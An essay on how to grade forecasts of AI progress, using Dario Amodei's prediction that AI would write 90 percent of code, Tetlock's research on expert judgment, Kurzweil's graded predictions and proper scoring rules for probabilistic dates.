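# Judging AI forecasts by their dates, their model of progress or their direction

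## What can be graded in a forecast of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or what it will change, by some future time. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have made many, and enough deadlines have passed that people can start checking who was right. Those who check often disagree even when they agree on the facts, because they are grading different things. Some look only at the date. Others look at whether the forecaster understood what drives progress, or was right to expect more of it than most people did. The same forecast can do well on one test and badly on another.

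A short forecast from 2025 shows the problem. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. On 10 March 2025 he took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked about jobs, he turned to programming, where he thought AI was improving fastest. He said "we are not far from the world" "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He then said that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

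He added that a human programmer would still have to decide what the software was for, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, a qualification mostly missing from the later arguments. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as those tasks remained, and eventually to take over those tasks too.

Amodei was more confident in the first half of the forecast than in the second. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, but said only that it *may* be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. Within days, press reports dropped this distinction. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, reported him as saying that AI will write every line of code within a year. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the 90 percent as a share of "all the code produced", although Amodei said only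 "the code".

### Whose code, what counts, and by when

If he meant all the code in the world, he missed by a wide margin. In September 2025, at about the six-month mark, two reporters at The Information asked Claude to judge the forecast, and it answered "Grade: F". Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that made it into finished products. A chatbot's reading of some surveys is weak evidence, but other figures from around then look similar. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, a similar figure at Salesforce, and a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 29%.

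The share has since risen unevenly. In April 2026, Google's chief executive put it at 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article reports a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated "or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but these surveys suggest that AI was still not writing 90% of ordinary professional developers' code by the autumn of 2026, a year after Amodei's outer deadline.

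The charitable reading is that Amodei meant the code at Anthropic, and he later defended his prediction this way. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked this claim the same month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that the prediction had probably failed even on the charitable reading. As best he could tell, a minority of teams had reached about 90%, while the company-wide average was "more like 50%".

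That 50% refers to *merged* code, which goes into a shared codebase that colleagues use or customers eventually run. Programmers also write plenty of code they never merge, such as a script that draws one chart and is then thrown away. Greenblatt thought the AI share at Anthropic was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if you count all code that was at all useful, including throwaway scripts. He didn't think most listeners would understand "90 percent of the code" that way, and he is probably right, because people don't usually count throwaway scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

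Anthropic later made the same distinction in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders had been quoting 90% or more because their estimates included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because its method of tracing who wrote a line has gaps and because the lines it cannot trace to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

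Much higher figures appeared in between. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI had written 100% of his code for over two months, and "pretty much 100%" across the company. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon also claimed 100% for himself. When Nolan asked Anthropic that same month, a spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%. Cherny's figure for himself may well be exact, but he is far from a typical programmer.

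The latest figure comes from documents Anthropic filed with US regulators ahead of its stock market listing. Citing the amended filing, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). The French trade press also reported the figure, for example in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

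On the Anthropic reading, the merged share was near 50% seven months after the forecast, between 70% and 90% at ten months, above 80% at fourteen and above 90% at eighteen. Different people counted in slightly different ways, so the date it passed 90% is uncertain. It seems most likely to have done so between May and September 2026, fourteen to eighteen months after the forecast rather than the predicted three to six. Greenblatt had guessed nine to fifteen months, so he may also have been a little early.

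Amodei also gave a second deadline, and John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put it in his calendar expecting to laugh at it. When the year was up, he judged in *Claim Chowder* (2026), dated 13 March 2026, that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be generating 90% of that day's lines of code, and probably more. His estimate appears to contradict the surveys, probably because he was counting different code. The surveys cover what professional developers contribute at work, while Gruber had in mind the many apps, services and libraries that nobody would have written without AI. A survey of developers can easily miss much of that code.

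Amodei graded his forecast that AI would write 90% of code in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, naming Anthropic and many of its customers. He said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it was more than ten months old. He then called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had heard it as a prediction that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary. He described several stages to show how far apart those claims are. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90%, then 100%, of an engineer's present tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only at a stage beyond that.

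### The date, model and direction criteria

The grading so far has used the **date criterion**, which judges a forecast by whether the stated event happened by the stated time, as worded. Amodei's forecast failed if it meant all code. It also failed if it meant Anthropic's merged code, though that event did happen about a year late. If it meant everything Claude typed at Anthropic, including scripts, it may have been close to right. The grade depends on the forecast's wording, and his left open the most important choice, which was what code to count.

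The **model criterion** means grading a forecast on whether the proposed causes of progress, and their sizes, match what happened. Earlier in the same Council on Foreign Relations talk, Amodei proposed a cause, the scaling hypothesis, which he and the people who later founded Anthropic with him had adopted around 2019. According to this hypothesis, fairly simple AI systems get better at all kinds of mental work at once when they are trained with more computing power and more data. He argued that the trends that had taken AI from barely coherent sentences to useful programming would take it further.

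He thinks this has held up. In the interview with Patel, he said that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017 and that it now also covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. He said that models were improving steadily with the amount of this training, as they had with earlier kinds.

One reason not to give the forecast a clear pass is that scaling explains why models would improve at programming, but not how fast. It is compatible with reaching 90% at almost any date, whether in six months or eighteen. Amodei partly conceded this to Patel when he said he didn't know that he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

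The other reason comes from Gruber, who found the original remark "facile" because it pictured AI taking over lines that people would otherwise have written. Much of the AI code was instead added on top of what people wrote. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day while an AI tool produces another 1,000, the AI share is 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%, even though the tool has replaced none of the programmer's work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the total there certainly grew. A forecaster can therefore get the percentage right but be wrong about how it would come about, which is what you would need to know to predict jobs.

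The **direction criterion** means grading a forecast on whether it lay on the correct side of a named baseline, which is a rival forecast or a prevailing expectation, such as the expert median. An obvious rival to Amodei's forecast came the day after his talk, when Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said at the SXSW festival that he expected AI to write "more like 20-30% of the code" and "not 90%", as Fore reported. Google's share of AI-written code at the time was a little over 25%.

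Amodei's forecast did well compared with Krishna's. Google's share tripled in about a year. Even the figures from surveys of ordinary developers, 42% and 47%, are above the top of Krishna's range, so anyone who used his number to plan for 2026 planned for too little AI.

But the verdict changes with the date and the measure. In September 2025, when Amodei's six months ran out, Claude's estimate for code in finished products was 20 to 25%, inside Krishna's range. If you measure distance instead of side, Krishna is still ahead on the industry-wide reading, since 47% is 17 points above his upper figure and 43 points below Amodei's. Krishna also seems to have given no date, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. Judging by direction therefore requires specifying which baseline applies and when to check the forecast.

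### The parts of a forecast

Much of this trouble was avoidable. A complete forecast has five parts, and Amodei's remark was missing some of them.

- The *event* is what will happen, in terms that a stranger could check. "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" needed a codebase and a rule for what counts.
- The *date* is the time by which it will happen. Amodei gave a range, three to six months, which is more than many forecasters do.
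- The *probability* is how likely the forecaster thinks the event is by that date. Amodei gave none for the code forecast, only "I think" and "may". He did give one for a much larger forecast in the same talk, that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields: "maybe 70 or 80 percent".
- The *conditions* are whatever the forecaster takes for granted. Amodei told Patel that an invasion of Taiwan which destroyed the chip factories there could delay AI by years. If a forecaster says in advance that his prediction assumes no such war, and the war comes, the prediction is void and nobody should mark it wrong. If he brings up the condition only afterwards, it is an excuse.
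- The *proposed cause* is why the event should happen, which here was scaling.

Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, made a more specific forecast in one sentence. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast includes an event, a date and a probability, though people will still argue about what counts as "fully".

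### Median and modal dates

Forecasters who attach probabilities often spread them over many years, so "the date they predicted" can mean either the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two can be years apart in AI forecasts because the probabilities tend to be skewed. The event can't happen earlier than now, but it could be delayed for decades or never happen.

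Here is an invented forecaster's view of some AI milestone, with year 1 as the coming year.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 to 9 | 5% each year | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

The modal date is year 2, since no other single year has as much as 20%. The median date is in year 4, when the running total passes 50%. Suppose the forecaster tells a newspaper that year 2 is the most likely year, and the event hasn't happened by the end of that year. Critics will call it a failed prediction, even though the forecaster gave a 70% chance that the event wouldn't have happened by then. A story that follows one path month by month, as the scenario *AI 2027* does, is especially easy to misread in this way, because readers naturally assume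 the writers thought the event would probably happen by the date in the story.

The same question applies to "three to six months". Greenblatt guessed that Amodei's median was about four and a half months, and that this implied roughly a 65% chance of success within six. If so, Amodei left a 35% chance of missing the deadline, and one miss should not count heavily against him. Greenblatt reckoned that his own forecast, had he written one down, would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", which means he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than double the probability that Amodei did. Doing one bit worse than a well-informed sceptic is a much milder description of the miss than an "F".

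### Terms that forecasters use

A few technical terms come up in nearly every forecast of AI progress.

**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forecasters define it differently, so two of them can give dates ten years apart while expecting much the same future. Amodei's nearest equivalent is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that is as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any job a person can do remotely on a computer.

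A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. SWE-bench, a well-known example, gives a model a real bug report and the relevant software, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores on it rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, a benchmark can't measure further progress.

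The **time horizon** partly avoids that problem. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the AI takes. The evaluation group METR maintains the best-known version. According to Anthropic's summary of it, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks two years later.

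**Effective compute** is the computing power used in training, multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it. In his 2025 talk to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei estimated that better algorithms were making a given level of AI about four times cheaper each year, while spending was growing about tenfold. If the price of computing power had stayed constant, effective compute would have grown about fortyfold a year, with spending accounting for only a factor of ten.

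**Uplift** is how much faster people or companies work because they use AI. Most people who ask what share of code AI writes want to know the uplift, but the share is a poor guide to it. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive as they would be without AI, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of very low-value code.

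Anthropic's own staff were more optimistic. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and noted that developers tend to overestimate the effect. Counting lines of code gives even higher figures. 金融界 reports that the amended filing puts code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Three months earlier, Anthropic's multiple was eight. Given the size of the jump, the two numbers probably don't count the same thing, and even if they do, it would be odd to conclude that each engineer had become 45 times as useful.

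The best evidence from outside the AI companies also points to a gap between code and results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares how work changed at 718 companies that adopted AI programming tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the amount of software the companies produced did not increase as much. With AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own, the bottleneck was human code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. Anthropic describes the same bottleneck in its own offices.

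### Why people fight over the verdict

Amodei's 90% figure is worth arguing about because he is still making forecasts. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, Nolan reports. His company has said it expects enormously powerful AI by early 2027. Governments and investors have to decide how seriously to take these forecasts, and his record is one of the few things they can use to judge them.

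Greenblatt cared less about the missed prediction than about what followed it. He thought that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his own predictions look accurate, and that the phrase "absolutely true" was a bad sign for how Anthropic would handle a bigger miss later. He also worried about the effect of his own article, because executives will learn not to make specific predictions if they are publicly marked down for every one. He wrote that it was good that Amodei had made a few predictions, and that he would try to go out of his way to praise heads of AI companies if they made meaningful short-term ones.

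The criterion readers use to grade past forecasts affects how they treat new ones. A reader who accepts Amodei's own verdict will believe the Davos forecast and expect AI to be doing most of an engineer's job by January 2027 at the latest. A reader who accepts Claude's "F" will ignore it. A reader who thinks Amodei was right about the direction but gave timelines about three times too short will stretch "six to twelve months" to between a year and a half and three years, and plan for that.

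## The case for grading stated dates

The argument over Amodei's 90 percent went on for more than a year, and most of it was about what he had meant. If he had said "merged code at Anthropic, by 10 September 2025", anyone with access to the company's records could have settled it quickly. People who favour the date criterion want every forecast to be that specific. The forecaster fixes the date before anyone knows the outcome. A stranger can then check the forecast without asking what he meant, and he can't reinterpret it later to protect his reputation.

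Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert predictions since the 1980s, and the journalist Dan Gardner argue for grading stated dates in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They want pundits to make claims that pass "the clairvoyance test". A claim passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future, but couldn't read the forecaster's mind, could say whether it came true. "AI will transform work within a few years" fails this test. Gardner and Tetlock think famous pundits mostly avoid claims that would pass because they have little to gain from a fair contest. A well-known columnist would probably do no better than his readers, and a bit worse than a crude extrapolation of past trends.

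The argument for grading AI forecasts by their stated dates is that forecasters who miss a date are very good at explaining why the miss doesn't count. You can accept this argument and still find the causes of AI progress more interesting than its dates.

### What experts say after a miss

Most of the evidence for that comes from a study Tetlock ran for about twenty years. In the 1980s he had watched political advisers get the Soviet Union wrong and then explain away their errors, according to *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side seemed to learn much when events turned out differently.

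Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining at the next election, and the expert said how likely each one was. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts did about as well as someone who gives all three outcomes the same chance, and worse than simple formulas that extend recent trends.

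He also recorded what they said about their misses. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, lists seven defences. For a missed AI date they would go roughly like this:

- The test was unfair, because a condition behind the forecast never held.
- Something unlikely came in from outside, such as a war.
- It very nearly happened.
- It is still going to happen, just later. This is the **off-on-timing defence**.
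- Nobody could have known, because the future is too uncertain.
- It was the right mistake to make, since expecting AI too late would have been worse.
- It was bad luck.

Any of these defences can be true. A war over Taiwan, for example, would delay AI. But while the experts often said that their own failed forecasts had nearly come true, almost none of them said the same of other people's, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog.

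Tetlock divided his forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and trust none of them completely. Hedgehogs made bolder and less accurate forecasts than foxes, and relied more on the defences after serious mistakes.

Tetlock measured how much each type learned. He asked experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He then used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to calculate how much they should change their minds afterwards. When they were wrong, foxes shifted 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs only 19%, with some hedgehogs becoming more confident. When they were right, foxes shifted 60% as far as they should have and hedgehogs 80%. So the foxes learned about equally from success and failure, while the hedgehogs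 gave their successes about four times as much weight as their failures.

Tetlock changed the scoring to allow for these defences and checked whether the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes. In LeCompte's account of the results, adjusting for question difficulty helped both groups, so the gap stayed. Giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true wasn't enough, because the hedgehogs missed too often when they were boldest. Allowing for disputes about what had happened made no difference, since both groups raised them about equally often. Partial credit for near misses did help the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but it took an implausibly large amount of credit to close the gap.

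I think this is strong support for strict grading, at least for comparing groups. -->

If strict and forgiving scores rank forecasters in the same order, a grader may as well use the strict ones, which are simpler and harder to abuse. But that result covers tens of thousands of forecasts. On a single forecast such as Amodei's, the verdict can depend on how much credit the grader gives when the predicted event happens late.

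### Ray Kurzweil's record

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, believes that technology improves exponentially. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in short present-tense statements. Several groups have graded these statements, with very different results.

Kurzweil and his supporters put his accuracy at 86%. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 127. In another count, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108, or 94%.

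In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split the account of 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. (He is not the Armstrong who reviewed Tetlock's book.) The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, which signed up through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

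The lowest score, 7%, comes from a blogger who took the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, found an archived copy from the time, and graded the predictions from scratch.

| Grader | What they graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil and Diamandis | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 from the same book | 30% |
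| A blogger | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Leniency about dates doesn't explain the whole spread. Without the 12 predictions that were a year or two off, Kurzweil's 86% falls to 78%. The leniency he admits to therefore accounts for only eight of the 44 percentage points between his figure and that of Armstrong's volunteers.

Some of the remaining difference between the scores comes from which predictions each list includes. The 147 predictions, the 172 predictions and the Wikipedia entries are three different selections, so the difference between any two scores doesn't measure bias alone.

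A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader splits the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50% on the passage, although the technology didn't arrive and the second prediction only said that it wouldn't be everywhere. Splitting can also lower a score. Suppose a forecaster gets nine separate predictions right and describes one failed invention in four sentences. He scores 9 out of 10 if the invention counts as one prediction, but 9 out of 13, or 69%, if each sentence counts separately.

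Vague wording also lets graders be lenient about dates without saying so. A sentence like "computers are embedded in clothing" could mean all clothing, most clothing or one jacket in a shop. A reader of Armstrong's post suspected that Kurzweil called a technology common once anyone could buy it. If a gadget went on sale in 2009 and most people had one by 2016, a grader who marks "common in 2009" as true has accepted a prediction that was seven years off. Some of the 115 predictions that Kurzweil counts as plainly correct may have passed this way, so date leniency probably adds more to his score than the estimated eight points.

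The difference between 42% and 30% must come mostly from judgement, since both groups graded the same book. Some volunteers were probably more charitable than others, and some may not have known which technologies were already in use.

### Whether Kurzweil was right but late

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). The 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 predictions and were told to base them on the world as it was in 2019. These predictions did much worse than the ones for 2009. By one reader's tally, 24% of the judgements were true or weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, including that phone calls would routinely feature three-dimensional images projected through glasses and that convincing artificial touch would be widely available.

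Kurzweil's defenders reply that his timing was off but that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. This reply has some merit. A reader of Armstrong's first post pointed out that live captioning glasses and everyday machine translation had arrived only in the last few years, and that few people in 1999 would have expected them from the methods of the time. The same reader thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology.

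Armstrong suggested a fair way to test the reply. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 should look good in 2029 if he is simply ten years early, or in 2039 if things take twice as long as he expects. Someone who grades by dates can accept this test and still count the original forecasts as misses, because each version is a new forecast with a new deadline.

The grader can't leave the deadline open because, as Armstrong noticed, most of the predictions stay true once they come true. A forecaster's score on such a list will tend to rise as long as technology advances, so a grader who waits long enough will pass almost anyone who predicts feasible inventions.

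Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing also fit badly with a constant delay. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was predicting this for 2029, so the date had moved eighteen years in fifteen. If his first forecast had been ten years early, the event would have come in about 2021.

### Two current scorecards

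The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following one. By the 2026 edition it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

A partial hit is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for instance because the predicted event happened on too small a scale. In most years partial hits hardly affect the score. But the predictions from the 2025 edition produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so giving partial hits half credit raises that year's score from 20% to 45%. The writers grade their own predictions and tell readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They publish a reason for every verdict, which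 sceptics can check.

Their misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. It didn't, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. That also came true too late to count. They kept both as misses, arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

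With half credit counted, the forecasts scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The comparison is shaky because geopolitics and investment had only four graded forecasts each, and one more hit would have raised either score to 63%.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a newer project by AI Forecast Ledger, reports a much lower hit rate. It covers what its makers call "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 4 September 2026 it listed eleven forecasts. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. The correct one, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet, was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 that year, exactly the cutoff for gold. The four misses were Amodei's 90 percent, Geoffrey Hinton's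 forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

Surprising predictions get more attention and fail more often, so the 20% figure doesn't show that AI forecasters are usually wrong. Tetlock similarly found that, among the experts he studied, those more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident.

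The effect can be strong. Suppose a hundred people each name the year by which some milestone will arrive. Ten say 2026, ten say 2027, and so on up to 2035. The milestone arrives in 2031, so the fifty people who said 2031 or later were right, and the group's median forecast was close. But newspapers quote the ten who said 2026, because the earliest date is the most exciting. The share of forecasters judged correct is then 0% if we count only those quoted in newspapers and 100% if we count only the ten most cautious.

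Deadlines add to the problem because forecasts with early dates fail first. The Ledger still lists Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years and Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is a decade away as pending. A new scorecard will therefore contain a disproportionate number of verdicts on the most aggressive dates.

The best protection is to choose what to grade before knowing how it turned out. The *State of AI Report* does this by grading its whole list of predictions every year, though its writers still pick their own questions. Random selection also works. Before recruiting any volunteers, Armstrong drew ten of Kurzweil's predictions at random and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one that he couldn't classify.

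### Does grading results improve forecasts?

The argument so far has been about judging forecasts fairly, but grading people on results might also make them better at forecasting. Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues tested this in an experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017).

They used a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 and had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. The 1,850 participants gave probabilities and could revise them until each question closed. All the participants in the main comparison took the same 90-minute training course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three systems:

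- Under *outcome accountability*, only the accuracy of their forecasts counted.
- Under *process accountability*, only the quality of their work counted. Half the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated their written reasoning.
- Under the *hybrid* system, accuracy and process counted equally.

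The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, a penalty that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season.

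A separate group with no accountability did worst, at 0.41. That figure is less reliable because the researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and its members were untrained. The lack of training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since trained and untrained forecasters under outcome accountability scored almost the same.

The advantage was smaller for individuals than for group averages, and it wasn't statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy. Process accountability had the benefit of producing more persuasive explanations. These led readers to revise their forecasts 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the outcome group, though the revisions were no more helpful.

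This is decent evidence for grading people on results, but it doesn't count against the model criterion, because "process" here meant good working habits. Nobody checked whether the participants had correctly identified the causes of events. The participants also got feedback on about three questions a month, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold with less feedback. Someone who makes one large AI forecast and waits five years for the answer has far less to learn from.

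### Do strict grades reward vague and safe forecasts?

The most common complaint about strict grading is that it teaches forecasters to be vague. Kurzweil made hundreds of dated predictions and people still mark him down for them, while a rival who said only that computers would change everything would have no misses. Armstrong thanked Kurzweil for having "the guts and the courtesy" to write his predictions down with dates. Greenblatt worried that grading Amodei strictly would teach forecasters the same lesson.

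Part of the answer is to count unclear predictions in the total, so that vagueness doesn't raise a forecaster's score. Armstrong's nine volunteers judged 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true and 46% false, and couldn't decide about the rest. If a grader drops the undecided ones, his score rises from 42% to 48%.

Vague forecasts are also less useful. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing numerical probabilities with broad categories, such as the range covered by the word "likely", made the forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who uses such words instead of numbers is usually discarding information.

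Safe forecasts are harder to deal with because they are clear. The prediction for 2019 that Armstrong's volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The second most accurate was that privacy would still be a major political and social issue despite strong encryption. Neither prediction required a theory of exponential technology. A forecaster could score 95% by making only predictions like these.

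The *State of AI Report* says it avoids such predictions because forecasting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing." That promise covers only its own forecasts. A better solution is to ask everyone the same questions, as tournaments do, so that nobody can gain by picking easy ones. When forecasters have chosen their own questions, a grader can at least compare their scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that current trends will continue. Nobody did this for Kurzweil. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, but he admitted that he had no decent way to work out what chance would be.

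Tschoegl and Armstrong defend bold forecasters on other grounds. Tschoegl had worked as an economic forecaster for a bank in Tokyo. His clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. On this view, a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus becomes useless, even if his accuracy improves.

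That is a good reason to listen to bold forecasters, but not to give them higher marks. The clients in Tokyo could use an extreme forecast without believing it. Gardner and Tetlock accept that hedgehogs produce more than their share of spectacular successes, but reply that these come with a high rate of false alarms. Whether the successes justify the false alarms is a value judgement, and people can only make it if someone has counted the false alarms.

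The economist John Cochrane raised another objection. He argued that hedgehogs are strongest at conditional forecasts, which say what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy, and that plain questions about dates miss this strength. Gardner and Tetlock thought the idea worth testing but doubted it. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy that a forecaster had in mind, so after a miss he can always say that his condition wasn't met. Gardner and Tetlock also pointed to evidence that people judge probabilities worse as they add conditions. Even clever forecasters sometimes rate a dam collapse that drowns many people in California as more likely than a mass drowning there from any cause, which can't be right because the second includes the first.

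Gardner and Tetlock proposed a sort of *Consumer Reports* for pundits that would track each one's accuracy on each subject. They expected trouble finding people willing to take part. The heads of AI companies have the same reasons to decline as famous columnists, and more money at stake.

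## How to score a date given as a probability

A scorecard like the one Gardner and Tetlock proposed is easy to use when a pundit names a single year. Careful AI forecasters usually spread their probability over many years instead. They give almost any outcome some chance, so the grader has to work out how much credit they deserve for the chance they gave to what happened.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a typical forecast of this kind. In a forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave 2060 as their median date for advanced AI, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. If the other 10% is split evenly between the two sides, they gave advanced AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, 45% between 2035 and 2060, 45% between 2060 and 2120, and 5% after 2120 or never. Taking the forecast literally means judging the group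 on all four probabilities. If advanced AI arrives in 2034, the group should be scored on the 5% chance it gave to that outcome, rather than on being 26 years off. Giving 5% is worse than giving 20% and better than giving 1%.

### Three scoring rules

The obvious scoring method, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, shows this with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 points per roll, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

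Under a **proper scoring rule**, forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe, as Gneiting and Raftery explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Three such rules are useful for dates, all written here as penalties, so lower is better.

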